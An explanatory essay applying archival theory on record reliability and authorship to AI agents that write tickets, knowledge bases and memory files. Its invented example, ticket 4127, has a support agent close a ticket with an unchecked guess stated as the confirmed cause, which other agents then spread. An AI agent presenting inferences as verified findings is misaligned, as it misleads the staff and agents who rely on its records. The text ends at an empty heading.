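# Keeping organizational records trustworthy when AI agents can write to them

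## What happens when AI agents write to records that others rely on?

Organizational memory consists of the documents, records and notes that staff and systems consult to learn what the organization did, decided or found. In most companies it is spread across many systems. Tickets track a request or fault from the first complaint to the closing note. Memos and case files contain decisions and supporting papers. Wikis and knowledge bases hold explanatory articles, and runbooks give step-by-step instructions for recurring jobs such as restarting a failed server. Until recently, people wrote nearly all the prose in these systems. AI agents now write some of it, and they also keep their own memory files, which other agents and sometimes staff read.

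An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) defines a tool as a function the agent can call to access, analyse or modify something outside itself. A chatbot without tools can draft a closing note for a ticket, but an agent with the right tool can also save the note and close the ticket. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files and delegating tasks to other agents among the things agents do "with little to no human oversight".

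### From stored text to action and back

The language model inside an agent retains nothing from one task to the next. It works from the text in its context window, the limited amount it can take in at once. Retrieval software searches the stored documents for passages that seem relevant to the task and adds them to the window alongside the user's request. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a common method that turns each passage into a list of numbers and looks for the nearest matches. Du notes that this kind of index can find what is most similar to a question but cannot identify what caused what. A false passage will rank as high as a true one that matches the question equally closely.

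In the formal account in *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026), memory changes an agent's behavior only through the text it retrieves, while the model's parameters stay fixed. So one sentence in a wiki can redirect every agent that retrieves it, on the day somebody saves it, without retraining. Du describes a loop of writing, managing and reading, in which an agent's decisions determine what it stores and the stored text shapes its later decisions. Du warns that one bad write can pollute the store for many steps afterwards.

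Microsoft sells an agent, Azure SRE Agent, that runs this whole loop as it investigates faults in cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge*, when somebody reports a problem, the agent searches past incidents, saved facts and uploaded documents, then works on the fault. Thirty minutes after the conversation goes quiet, it stores the symptoms, the steps that worked, the steps that failed and the root cause. When the same resource fails again, those notes come up first. Users can browse the notes and follow a link back to the original conversation, but Microsoft's *Memory system in SRE Agent preview* says the agent benefits from them "whether you review them or not".

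One agent may rely on a record that another agent wrote. GitHub (2026) describes an agent that reviews code, notices that a version number must match in three files, and stores that fact with the file and line references and a reason. Later, an agent that writes code retrieves the entry, and GitHub prompts it to open the cited lines and confirm the fact before using it. This is a sensible precaution, but it works because the code is still there to read. Many entries in an organization's memory concern past events, and checking them depends on logs, which may not exist.

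### Ticket 4127

In an invented example, a company's ordering service stops one night, and an AI support agent takes the ticket, number 4127. The agent finds error messages about failed connections and sees that a security certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity to other programs, expired that week. It renews the certificate and restarts the server, and the service comes back. It then closes the ticket with a note that an expired certificate caused the outage, which it inferred but did not check. The real cause was a full disk, and the restart happened to delete enough temporary files for the server to run again.

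A knowledge agent then turns the ticket into a knowledge-base article with instructions to renew the certificate when the ordering service goes down. Weeks later, the disk fills up again. An incident agent retrieves the article because its wording matches the new alarm, and starts renewing a certificate that is still valid for months. A new engineer on duty finds the same article and has no reason to doubt it, so both work on the certificate throughout the outage while the disk stays full.

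The example closely resembles software already on the market. ServiceNow's *IT Service Management AI agent collection Wrap-up and resolve incident agentic workflow*, documentation updated in March 2026 for a widely used ticketing product, describes a workflow in which one agent writes the root cause and resolution steps from the work notes and comments already in the ticket. Another agent looks for a matching knowledge-base article and, if the user asks, drafts a new one. A person approves the resolution notes before the software adds them. ServiceNow's *KB generation* lists the ticket's descriptions, resolution notes, work notes and comments as the sources for the articles. All of this is text about the fault, so an approver who did not work on the outage has the same text to go on as the agent and will probably approve a wrong cause if it reads well.

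Something like the second half of the example has happened at Amazon. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report on a meeting about outages of the company's retail site. An internal document for the meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but the reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon disputed the reporting and said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed user error and said its own systems had allowed the error to do more damage than it should have. Amazon does not suggest that an agent wrote the outdated page, so the case illustrates only the reading half of the cycle.

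### How much agents already write

The figures for 2026 count downloads, survey answers and agent runs. They do not count entries written, and they support only rough conclusions.

Stein, at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that modify something outside the agent, for instance by editing files, sending email or operating a browser, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Much of this increase has little to do with organizational records, since software development accounted for 90% of downloads and office and administrative work for about 1%. Stein also cautions that downloads may reflect what developers are trying out more than what companies run every day.

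*The State of Agentic AI in ITSM 2026* (2026), by the analyst firm ITSM.tools, surveyed 256 people who work in IT service management, the running of help desks and internal IT support. Eighteen per cent reported using agents to triage and resolve incidents autonomously, and 18% reported using them to create and improve knowledge-base content autonomously. Fifteen per cent described their broader use of AI as partially autonomous in limited processes, and 6% as largely autonomous across several. HCL Software sponsored the survey, and ITSM.tools found respondents through social media and a trade show, so the sample probably overrepresents people interested in AI. A fair guess is that somewhat under a fifth of IT departments have agents that write knowledge articles on their own. Half of the respondents' organizations planned to move further towards agents within twelve months. Respondents named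 poor data quality as a barrier more often than any other (32%).

Product documentation shows which features vendors ship and which they turn on by default, though not how often customers use them. ServiceNow turns on its article-writing function by default, according to *Generate a knowledge article from the Service Operations Workspace for ITSM*. GitHub did the same with shared agent memory for individual paying users in March 2026, according to *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026), but left the choice to administrators in larger organizations. In Confluence, Atlassian's widely used company wiki, agents create and edit live pages, and a single prompt can have one draft release notes, publish them and share a public link. Atlassian reports more than five million agent runs a month there, counting every kind of use. Notion's *What are Custom Agents?* describes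 agents that run in the background on schedules and triggers, filing bugs and updating records. SAP's *Knowledge Creation Agent* describes an agent that analyses new customer tickets and publishes an article back to the ticket it came from.

Government offices are less far along, at least in public. Federal News Network's *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records* describes a panel, sponsored by a software vendor, at which J.D. Smith of the US Defense Department's Washington Headquarters Services discussed plans for AI agents to manage records. The agents would identify, classify and file records and add missing metadata, the descriptive data people use to find and interpret a file. They would label the records rather than write their contents, but a wrong label can still hide a record or get it destroyed early.

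### What is different about an agent's entry

Some of the problems that worry critics of agent writing existed before agents. People have always written wrong tickets, and a tired engineer could have closed ticket 4127 with the same guess.

AI agents can produce records in much larger quantities than before. Zendesk (2025), which makes help-desk software, offers a function that reads the last 30 days of a company's tickets and proposes a help centre of up to 40 articles, which staff can review and edit before publishing. In *Open Knowledge format v0.2 tackles agentic trust*, McVeety and Hormati (2026), who work at Google on a file format for knowledge that agents write and read, describe a hypothetical agent that generates ten thousand entries overnight. Writing an article used to take somebody an hour, and that effort kept many half-formed guesses out of the knowledge base. When an agent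 writes up every conversation half an hour after it ends, the effort no longer filters out those guesses, and no more people are available to check the results than before.

The number of readers has grown too. In *Nobody has been in charge for decades*, Wang (2026) reports that agents made 257 million requests in August 2026 to sites hosted by Mintlify, the documentation-hosting company he runs, while people loaded 131 million pages. The two numbers are not quite comparable, because one agent can make many requests for a single question, and Wang concedes that his company stands to gain from the argument. Even so, a bad page on such a site now has a large audience of agents, which read faster than people do.

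Whether agents overstate their confidence is harder to establish. ServiceNow advertises that its generated articles follow pre-configured templates and tone, which is evidence of uniformity but not of overconfidence. Uniformity does some harm by itself, though, because a person's own wording often shows how much they knew. "Think it was the cert, didn't have time to look" is a poor closing note, but it makes clear that the cause is a guess. In a template's root-cause field, a guess looks the same as a confirmed finding, so the reader of ticket 4127 loses the one clue that would have prompted them to check the disk.

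McVeety and Hormati point out that a wiki page written by a person comes with an implicit guarantee, because readers can hold the writer to account if it is wrong. Wang adds that a person who senses something off in a page may ask a colleague, whereas an agent takes the version it found. The archival scholar Geoffrey Yeo observed in 2013 that we do not always take the trouble to verify the records we use, any more than we verify banknotes. But people had the option, and the new engineer could have asked whoever closed the ticket how they knew. With 4127 there is no person to ask, and asking the agent again may produce only a fresh reading of its own note.

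### Records, memory entries and two kinds of store

Agents write different kinds of things, and the kind affects how far people can rely on them. The broadest category is the document, which includes drafts and stray copies. A record is narrower. InterPARES Trust's *record [English]*, from the glossary of a research project on digital records, defines it as a document that someone makes or receives in the course of a practical activity and sets aside for action or reference. All records are documents, as Duranti (2005) writes in *R is for Recordari*, but a draft closing note that the support agent threw away was never a record. Ticket 4127 is one because it came out of the handling of an outage and the company kept it. For electronic records, Preston (2006), in *Concept of Record*, also requires a fixed form, stable content, explicit links to related records, and identifiable persons, including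 an author and an addressee.

A memory entry is text that an agent saves for later use by itself or by other agents, and it often fails those tests. When Microsoft's agent updates one of its knowledge files, it merges in the new information and removes anything outdated or incorrect. This keeps the file useful, but nobody can tell from the file alone what it contained on the night of the outage. Under one older definition in the InterPARES glossary, a record serves as an extension of human memory or as a way to demonstrate accountability. An entry that an agent can overwrite at any time may work well enough as memory, but it is of little use for demonstrating accountability.

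A statement is not true just because it is in a record. Ticket 4127 may be genuine and unaltered since the agent closed it, but it is still wrong about the disk. Archival theory therefore distinguishes a record's authenticity from its reliability, which is its capacity to stand for the facts it states. The engineer at two in the morning needs to know what she can take as given. A working store holds drafts, notes and agent memory that nobody is entitled to rely on without checking. A trusted store holds entries that staff and agents may rely on without checking each one again. Promotion moves an entry from a working store to a trusted store after a defined check. In the invented company, the support agent's guess went from a closing note to a knowledge-base article without such a check, and readers trusted the article because of where they found it.

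Agents appear to do the same. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that shared a store. Once a false and uncontested claim had entered the store, an agent answering from the store alone repeated it in 97% to 99% of trials. The company therefore has to decide which entries its staff and agents may rely on, and on what grounds, before the incident agent and the new engineer read about the certificate in the article.

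## What makes a record trustworthy in archival theory?

Archivists' methods for deciding when to rely on a document go back to disputes over forged charters. According to *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989), people in the ancient world accepted a document as authentic because it was kept in a temple, treasury or public archive. Forgers exploited this by depositing their work there, and the emperor Justinian's sixth-century law code eventually included practical rules for recognizing fakes.

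A systematic method came much later, out of a quarrel between religious scholars. In 1675 the Jesuit Daniel van Papenbroeck published general principles for judging old parchments, but he misapplied them and declared a genuine charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I a forgery. This discredited a whole class of royal charters, most of which belonged to the Benedictine monastery of Saint-Denis. Jean Mabillon, a Benedictine who had worked there, replied in 1681 with *De Re Diplomatica*. He sorted about two hundred documents into broad categories and examined their material, ink, script, wording, seals and signatures. His book founded diplomatics, the discipline of judging whether a document is genuine from its form, the persons involved and the procedure that produced it.

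Diplomatists examine how a document came into being rather than its content. This suits a reader who could not observe the events, such as Mabillon or the new engineer reading ticket 4127.

Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at the University of British Columbia, argued from the late 1980s that archivists should apply the old discipline of diplomatics to modern records. Between 1994 and 1997, a team at her university applied it to electronic records. Duranti and MacNeil describe the work as mainly deductive, because the team started from general premises about records and asked whether they held in electronic systems. A task force at the US Department of Defense helped turn the results into models that system designers could use. The InterPARES project, an international study of how to preserve authentic electronic records, followed in 1999 and compared the theory with working systems.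 MacNeil chaired its authenticity task force and reports the findings in *Providing Grounds for Trust II*. The project's current phase concerns AI, and Duranti (2025), in *AI for Archives, by Archives, in Archives*, counts 101 partner organizations in 42 countries.

### Reliability, accuracy and authenticity

Duranti writes in *From Digital Diplomatics to Digital Records Forensics* that a digital record is trustworthy if it is reliable, accurate and authentic. A record can have one of these qualities and lack the others.

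A reliable record can stand for the facts it states. *Reliability and Authenticity*, by Duranti, gives the example of a certificate of citizenship, which lets an official treat the holder as a citizen without further inquiry. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how tightly the organization controls its creation. A complete form usually includes a date and a signature. The organization controls creation through rules about who may sign, who else must report the same fact, and how the document is routed. Duranti compares a memo that a manager signs and sends through the records office with one that the manager simply emails to an employee. Both are originals, but the employee can safely act on the signed memo and should verify the emailed one.

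Accuracy is the correctness and precision of a record's content. Earlier diplomatists had no separate term for it because they treated it as part of reliability and authenticity. Duranti separates it for digital records because data are easily corrupted when they move between systems or during an upgrade.

A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and has not been tampered with or corrupted. Authenticity has two parts, identity and integrity. A record's identity consists of the attributes that distinguish it from other records, such as its author, its dates and the matter it concerns. A record has integrity if it is complete and unaltered in its essentials, which depend on its purpose. In MacNeil's example, an email can lose its original appearance and keep its integrity as long as the text, names and date survive. A map would also have to keep its colors.

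Proving that a record is authentic does not make it any more reliable than it was at the start, as Duranti pointed out in 1995. Her example was an electronic message with a seal or a time stamp. Suppose a ticketing system shows which agent closed ticket 4127 and when, and the edit log shows that nobody has changed the ticket since, but the ticket gives the wrong cause for an outage. The ticket is authentic, but it was never reliable, because the agent filled in every field without being required to show evidence for the cause. Similarly, a company that adds a cryptographic signature to every note its agents write will be able to prove that nobody altered a note, even if the note records only a guess.

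A record can also be inauthentic but accurate. Medieval landowners who lost their charters in fires or wars sometimes made new ones with the same content and counterfeit seals. Duranti explains that these were forgeries, although the information in them was true. Similarly, if an engineer had secretly rewritten ticket 4127 under the agent's name to blame the disk, the ticket would be inauthentic even though it gave the right cause.

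A reliable record can still be false. Archivists judge reliability from a record's form and the procedure used to make it, and a careful engineer who follows a strict procedure can still be wrong. Readers can reasonably presume that a record is true if it is both reliable and authentic. Duranti argues that to rely on a record, users need to know that someone competent made it under controlled circumstances, soon after the events, and had a duty or a direct interest to get it right. She wrote that electronic records, as organizations then produced them, "might be authentic, but they are certainly not reliable". She blamed the ease of creating them and the freedom from forms and procedures that came with it. Both complaints apply more strongly to a system that writes up every conversation automatically.

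### What a record consists of

The British Columbia team listed seven components of a record: medium, content, form, persons, action, context and archival bond. A paper record holds these together physically, but an electronic system can store them in different places, so they stay together only if somebody deliberately links them. The InterPARES researchers later made the medium part of the record's technological context, because an electronic record moves between storage devices without its message changing.

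*The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments* (Duranti and Thibodeau, 2006) lists the characteristics that the first phase of InterPARES considered necessary for a record. A record has a fixed form, so a system can present it again as it looked when it was first set aside. It has stable content, which nobody can overwrite, delete or add to. It takes part in or supports an action, such as the handling of an outage, and has an identifiable administrative context. It also involves at least an author, a writer and an addressee, roles that are hard to assign when an AI agent does the writing.

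The remaining characteristic is the archival bond, the link between a record and the other records of the same activity. A ticket number or classification code can express it. For ticket 4127, the bond should connect the closing note to the original alarm, the server's logs and the knowledge-base article that the other agent derived from the note. An engineer who doubted the article could then check it by following these links back to a log that showed a full disk. MacNeil reports that many of the systems in the InterPARES case studies did not capture the bond.

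Duranti and Thibodeau hold that anything an organization treats as a record in the course of an action is a record, and that an incomplete record is still a record, but a bad one. If a company lets its staff act on notes written by AI agents, it therefore cannot excuse flaws in those notes by saying that they are only notes.

### The eight InterPARES requirements

MacNeil's task force drew up eight requirements for judging whether an organization's electronic records are likely to be authentic. The table puts them in plain words and adds what each might mean in the invented company.

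| Requirement | What the organization has to show | Ticket 4127 |
|---|---|---|
| A.1 Attributes | Names, dates, subject, archival bond and attachments are explicit and stay linked to the record, as do the responsible offices and any later annotations or technical changes | The ticket shows which agent closed it and when, with links to the alarm and the logs |
| A.2 Access privileges | Only those with the authority can create, change, annotate, move or destroy records | The support agent can close a ticket but cannot edit it afterwards |
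| A.3 Loss and corruption | Procedures prevent, discover and correct damage to records | Staff can restore the ticket as it stood on the night of the outage |
| A.4 Media and technology | Records keep their identity and integrity when storage decays or software changes | The ticket survives a move to another ticketing product |
| A.5 Documentary forms | The organization, and no individual officer, decides what form the records of each procedure take | Closing notes have a field for the evidence behind the stated cause |
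| A.6 Authentication | If the law or the organization requires declarations of authenticity, rules say which records need one, who makes it and how | A named officer certifies the ticket for a regulator |
| A.7 Authoritative record | Where several copies exist, procedures identify the official one | Staff know whether the ticket or an agent's stored summary of it is official |
| A.8 Transfer of documentation | When records leave the live system, procedures determine which documentation goes with them | The archive receives the linked logs and an explanation of the ticket's fields |

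Requirement A.1 establishes a record's identity and gives a starting point for showing its integrity. The other seven concern the procedures around the record. The task force wrote all eight for archivists who take over records created by others, but MacNeil points out that they are just as relevant to the organization that creates the records. She also found counterparts for most of the project's requirements in the records-management standards of the time, including a draft ISO standard.

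None of the eight requirements covers whether a record's content is true. A.5 comes closest, because a company can design a form that requires the writer to state the evidence. An organization could meet all eight and still preserve for decades a record that gives the wrong cause of the outage.

The requirements are cumulative, so the presumption of authenticity grows stronger as an organization meets more of them and meets each one more fully. This makes sense because each addresses a different way a record can go wrong. Access privileges make tampering by outsiders less likely, for example, but don't protect against a failed disk, and backups can't supply a date that a record never had. MacNeil describes the standard of proof as circumstantial probability rather than certainty. She doesn't weight the requirements, so an archivist has to judge how much a missing one matters.

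Archives face a stricter rule after they take custody, when they must meet all of a separate set of requirements before they can attest that their copies are authentic. The difference seems reasonable, since an archive controls its own procedures but cannot improve how a company kept its tickets ten years earlier.

### Presuming authenticity and verifying it

An archivist presumes that a record is authentic by inferring it from known facts about how the organization made and kept its records. The archivist can do this for a whole ticketing system without opening any tickets. If the facts give too little support, the archivist has to verify authenticity by examining the records themselves and looking for evidence elsewhere. MacNeil's methods of verification include comparing records with backup tapes or with copies in other places, checking them against a register of correspondence, studying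 audit trails and taking testimony from a trusted third party.

A Canadian inquiry showed how both can fail. In 1996 a commission investigating the deployment of Canadian forces to Somalia asked for the national defence operations centre's logs, which were kept in an automated database of incoming messages. Duranti's *Concepts and principles for the management of electronic records* recounts that the commission found empty entries and missing and duplicate serial numbers. Investigators could not show that anybody had tampered with the logs, but could not rule it out. The centre had no standard procedure for the log, its security did not work, nobody audited the system, and staff tended to bypass it because it was awkward to use. The commissioners concluded that the logs were not a reliable record of what had happened there.

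The missing controls weakened the presumption and left investigators with little to verify the records against. Audit trails and independent copies help only if someone set them up beforehand. A backup copy could confirm that ticket 4127 is unaltered, but only something like the server's disk log could show that it is wrong. If the company deletes such logs after a month, nobody will be able to check the cause when the disk fills up again.

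### Does reliance count as evidence when agents do the relying?

Archivists and courts have traditionally presumed that records are authentic if the organization that created them relies on them in the ordinary course of business. MacNeil states this presumption but does not explain at length why reliance should count. A plausible reason is that people who use a record in their work may notice when something is wrong with it. If somebody alters a payroll record, an employee goes unpaid and complains. Years of use without such trouble are therefore some evidence that a record is sound.

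Scholars have disagreed about how far the presumption extends to electronic records. Duranti and MacNeil held that when an organization moves records to new software and keeps relying on them, that reliance "by itself authenticates them". In 1999 Duranti based the presumption on both continuing reliance and the procedural controls on creating and maintaining the records. MacNeil's task force went further and asked for evidence that the controls exist. It reasoned that a record is at risk whenever it crosses from one technology to another, which happens even when someone saves an electronic record and reopens it.

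Now suppose that an AI agent relies on a record, as the incident agent relied on the certificate article. A defender of the presumption can say that it still applies, because the creator of the records is the company and not its software. The company chose to let agents act on these articles and suffers the consequences when they are wrong, so the articles are records it relies on in the ordinary course of business.

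This is correct as a matter of definition, but it does not tell us how much the reliance proves. That depends on whether the reader would have behaved differently if the record had been bad. In terms of probability, the odds that a record is sound, once we learn that somebody relied on it, are

odds before × (chance of reliance if sound ÷ chance of reliance if unsound).

Suppose that experienced clerks go on using 95% of sound ledgers but only 20% of corrupted ones, because they notice most of the errors. Their reliance on a ledger then multiplies the odds that it is sound by almost five. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, agents that answered from a shared store alone relied on false claims 97% to 99% of the time. Even if the agents had repeated every true claim, their reliance would have multiplied the odds that a claim was true by at most about 1.03. A manager who put the odds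 that an entry was correct at four to one would raise them only to about 4.1 to one after seeing such agents rely on it.

The experiment tested false claims, not tampering, and an agent that can consult other sources may do better. But an agent that can consult only the store can no more easily tell that an entry was altered than that it was wrong from the start. Repeated retrieval does not help much either. If fifty agents retrieve the certificate article, this shows that the article matches a common query, but none of the fifty readings is an independent check.

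Some reliance by agents is evidence that a record can be trusted. GitHub's check against the cited lines of code can catch a false entry. Results can also expose a bad record, as when an agent dials a stored telephone number and reaches the wrong office. But results can also mislead. The ordering service's recovery after the restart seemed to confirm the wrong cause.

People's reliance on a record was never strong evidence by itself that the record was trustworthy. MacNeil reports that many organizations in the case studies seemed confident in their electronic records but had very few controls, and she calls such confidence "clearly misplaced". With agents, there may no longer be even an occasional clerk who notices a discrepancy. The safest course is to give automatic reliance almost no weight, and to count a use as evidence only when the reader had an independent way to discover an error.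 Otherwise a company returns to something like the ancient rule about temples and archives, under which a document gained authority from the place where people found it.

### Wikis, databases and the fixed document

Critics object that diplomatics presupposes finished documents, while much of what organizations now keep is never finished. Some of the best evidence comes from MacNeil's own task force. A surprising number of the systems in its early case studies did not appear to contain any records by diplomatic criteria, mostly because their contents kept changing, though MacNeil cautions that in some cases the researchers had too little information about the system. The researchers had also hoped to identify which formal elements each type of record needs to be authentic, but they could not, because the answer depended on the institution and the procedure.

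The organizations based their trust mainly on procedures and technology, such as audit trails. The researchers' analytical template covered these only in broad categories, so the researchers often could not tell which actions an audit trail captured, and therefore could not judge how far it supported the organization's trust. MacNeil concluded that diplomatics works well for digital objects that behave like traditional records and less well for fluid ones. She suggested paying less attention to whether a record is complete and unchangeable, and more to whether the system can track changes.

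Records-continuum writers, who treat the creation, keeping and later use of records as one continuous process, make a broader criticism. Sue McKemmish, a member of the same task force, has argued that a record's content may be fixed while the record itself is always becoming something else, because people keep placing it in new contexts. This describes ticket 4127 rather well, since the closing note became far more dangerous once another agent based instructions on it, even though its wording stayed the same.

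Duranti and MacNeil reply that the continuum approach blurs responsibility. They argue that the creator should answer for its actions through its records, and that a separate keeper should answer for the records. Their concern applies to agent memory, because an agent that writes a file, acts on it and later rewrites it is creator, user and keeper at once, and no other party can vouch for what the file used to contain.

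Early on, Duranti and MacNeil denied that a page assembled on screen from changing databases was a record, since it might be ten different documents in ten minutes. The second phase of InterPARES, from 2002 to 2006, led to a more flexible test, which Duranti calls bounded variability. An entity's content can count as stable even though its appearance varies, if fixed rules limit the changes and the same query always produces the same result. For example, the same statistics might appear as a pie chart, a bar chart or a table. Duranti contrasts such cases with dynamic entities, in which the data change frequently or the rules of presentation may vary. She regards these as only potential records until somebody redesigns the system or moves them to one that keeps records.

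Bounded variability resolves the criticism for part of what a company keeps, but it excludes much of the text that agents write. A closed ticket that looks different on a phone and on a desktop passes the test. A saved revision of a wiki page does not need the test, because the revision never changes. A live page that agents keep editing fails, and so does a memory file into which an agent merges new information while deleting the old. An answer that a language model composes from the knowledge base will usually fail as well, because the same question can produce a different answer the next time.

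For records whose content keeps changing, Duranti suggests in *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records* replacing fixity with the ability to track changes. The record would consist of a copy of the last version that appeared to a user, a log of changes and the descriptive metadata. Another option is to keep a copy of each version when someone retrieves it for use. She adds that the creator may stabilize its own fluid material at any time, but an archive that receives the material later has no right to do so. The problem remained in 2025, when Duranti reported that many records in a digital model of a university's buildings were dynamic and could not be preserved as they were.

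MacNeil's *Providing Grounds for Trust* lists four questions about content that can change: whether it is ever complete, how it can change, who has the authority to change it, and how far the system tracks the changes. A company can ask these questions about a wiki or a memory file without first deciding whether it is a record. If the answers are poor, the company can at least save the exact revision of an article that an agent retrieved, along with the time and the incident number. Then, if another agent has rewritten the certificate article by morning, investigators can still read the instructions that the incident agent followed during the night.

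## Who is the author of a record that an AI agent wrote?

An engineer who doubts a closing note will want to know who wrote it and on whose authority. Diplomatics has precise terms for the people who take part in making a record. Archivists need these terms to establish the record's identity, which is one of the two parts of its authenticity. Scholars defined the terms for people and institutions. For ticket 4127, software inferred the cause of the outage, chose the words and saved them in the company's name. Scholars disagree about how the terms apply to such software.

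### Five roles

The InterPARES 2 Project's *Glossary* (2025) defines five roles. The author is the person with the authority and capacity to issue the record, or the person on whose behalf or on whose orders somebody else issues it. The writer is the person with the authority and capacity to articulate its content. The originator is the person to whom the organization assigned the electronic address that the record comes from, such as an email account. The addressee is the person the record is intended for. The records creator is the person or organization that makes, receives or accumulates the record in the course of its activities.

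One person can fill several roles or pass a role to someone else. In a 1990 article, Duranti describes someone who goes on leave and asks a colleague to answer her letters along general lines. She remains the author of those letters, and the colleague is the writer. Duranti also analyses a commission that George III issued in Lower Canada. The king was its author, but the lieutenant-governor, Alured Clarke, was its writer and signed where the king would have signed. In Duranti's account, a clerk who compiles a text is its writer only if someone has delegated to the clerk the authority to decide the wording.

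"Person" here has its legal meaning, a subject of rights and duties. Companies and universities qualify because the law treats them as persons, and Duranti points out that human beings without rights would not qualify. AI agents have no legal standing, so they fall outside the definitions. A legislature could change this, but a company cannot change it through its own policies.

Duranti distinguishes competence, the authority and capacity to carry out an act, from responsibility, the obligation to answer for it. In a modern administration the same person usually has both, but an absolute monarch could carry out any act without having to answer for it. An AI agent can do a writer's work, but it cannot owe anyone an explanation or suffer the consequences of a mistake.

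### The agent as an instrument

Duranti strongly disagreed with some archivists who once proposed that the designers of electronic systems should count as part-authors of the records because they supply the "knowledge" the systems use. Her premises are that authors and writers are persons and that a computer system only carries out choices people have made. A spreadsheet that adds the tax to a sale follows its designer's instructions, much as an accountant and a secretary would follow an office's written procedure. She concludes that the system is an instrument of somebody's will, and that WordPerfect is not the author of a letter she writes with it. By the same reasoning, the company is the author of ticket 4127 and some member of its staff is the writer.

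Other fields offer some support for the premise about persons. Gorichanaz (2016), in *For Every Document, a Person*, finds that all the definitions of a document he analysed assume a human being. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, argues that the accepted philosophical theories of testimony commonly rule out testimony by a talking machine. But this is evidence of how scholars have defined their terms, mostly before machines could write fluent prose, and does not establish that they should keep those definitions.

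Yeo (2024) also favors continuity in the lecture *Artificial intelligence and the future(s) of archival theory and practice*. He expects AI to change archivists' daily work a great deal but is not convinced that it requires "a fundamental re-invention of conceptual ideas about archives". He argues that archives will still emerge from activities in the world and that people will still need to know their provenance. This supports keeping the framework of roles, though Yeo does not discuss who fills each role when software writes the record.

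The main objection is to Duranti's premise about human choices. When a spreadsheet adds tax, somebody could have stated the rule and predicted the result, but nobody at the company chose to blame the certificate, and nobody could have predicted that sentence from the agent's instructions. Yeo himself observes that people now often hand whole tasks to software sold as an "assistant". He mentions minutes of online meetings, which AI tools can write and people may or may not check.

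The company can reasonably be called the author of the ticket even if it didn't know what the agent wrote, because an author need not know what others issue in its name. Duranti opens her article with Charles II, who joked that his words were his own but his actions were his ministers'. Legally he was the author of all those actions, including many that he knew nothing about or openly opposed. This argument is much weaker for the role of writer. If the company names an engineer as the writer of a note she never saw, a reader who asks her how she knew about the certificate will learn nothing.

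### The agent as a new kind of writer

Other scholars think archivists need new terms. In *Positioning paradata* (2023), part of the InterPARES work on AI, Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh write that AI brings "an unfamiliar nonhuman agency" into archives and that this demands new concepts and vocabularies. Yeo cites D. Mordell's 2021 article *Neither physical nor juridical persons* as an example of the view that AI may lead archivists to rethink what records are.

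Applied to agents that write records, the argument would treat the agent as the writer of the note in ticket 4127. The writer is whoever articulates the content, and the agent alone decided which facts to include and how to word them. A list of the people involved would therefore omit the participant that best explains the note's content, so the role needs a name. Cameron and colleagues do not go this far. They discuss AI tools that archivists use to process records, and they propose documenting those tools better without making them persons.

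Calling the agent a writer is a problem because the InterPARES definition requires authority as well as skill with words. Readers who see a writer's name expect somebody to answer for the text. If the name belongs to an agent, the company can end an inquiry by saying that the agent wrote it. Yeo cites a similar warning, from a 2023 British government policy paper, that the autonomy of AI systems can make it harder to assign responsibility for what they do.

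An organization can name the agent in a record without calling it the writer. Diplomatics already has terms for people who take part in making only some records, such as witnesses and registration officers, and these terms describe what each person did. Paper letters often carried the typist's initials at the bottom, which identified who had typed the page but not who was responsible for its content. The label "Drafted by the support agent" could serve a similar purpose on a ticket, although an agent contributes far more to a text than a typist did.

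### The agent as part of the technological context

InterPARES researchers distinguish a record from the technology around it. In MacNeil's account, this technological context includes hardware, software, data, models of the system and the procedures for administering it. An agent is software, so an archivist could describe it as part of this context without changing the five roles. The archive would then keep a description of the agent, its version and its instructions alongside the description of the ticketing system.

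This is sensible and fits the view of the agent as an instrument, but a description of a system usually covers thousands of records. A description of the ticketing software applies equally to every ticket in it, while the engineer needs to know what the agent read and inferred on one particular night. The description also sits outside the record, where she is unlikely to look during an outage.

It also does not show her who was responsible. Huvila, in *Documenting AI Use in Humanities Research*, finds that existing frameworks for documenting AI often stress technical aspects and overlook human ones, and proposes recording both. Huvila writes about scholarship, but a company could make the same mistake by recording the exact version of its support agent but not who decided to let the agent close tickets.

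### When does an agent's text become a document?

Document theorists, who study what makes something a document, have approached the question from the reader's perspective. In *Documents in the Age of Non-Human Agency*, Olsen-Kristiansen and Lund (2024) report that their field had largely concluded that computers change how documents are produced but not the concept of a document. They reopen the question for language models, asking whether documents are still exclusively human expressions.

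*When AI outputs become documents* (2026) argues, from a close analysis of one long dialogue with ChatGPT, that text from a language model has no identifiable author and no witness behind it. According to the article, the text becomes a document when people decide where it begins and ends, give it a form and attribute responsibility for it. The article treats legal requirements for human oversight as "documentation thresholds", the practices an output must go through before people can cite it and hold someone accountable for it.

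One dialogue is a narrow basis for a theory, and a person was present throughout that dialogue. In the ticketing system, a template set the form months earlier, and nobody attributed responsibility for the note to anyone. The company's staff acted on ticket 4127, and Duranti and Thibodeau would call it a record, though a bad one. The company should therefore not take comfort in the fact that one could conclude the ticket never crossed the theory's threshold. The theory is more useful for describing what the company left out.

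An essay in Information Matters proposes basing trust on "institutional warrant", its term for the arrangements under which an organization trains and deploys a system and someone is accountable for it. Scholars of diplomatics similarly judge a document by the procedure that produced it. Good arrangements can justify some general confidence in an agent's notes, but an engineer can't use them to tell whether a particular note is wrong.

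### Four ordinary cases

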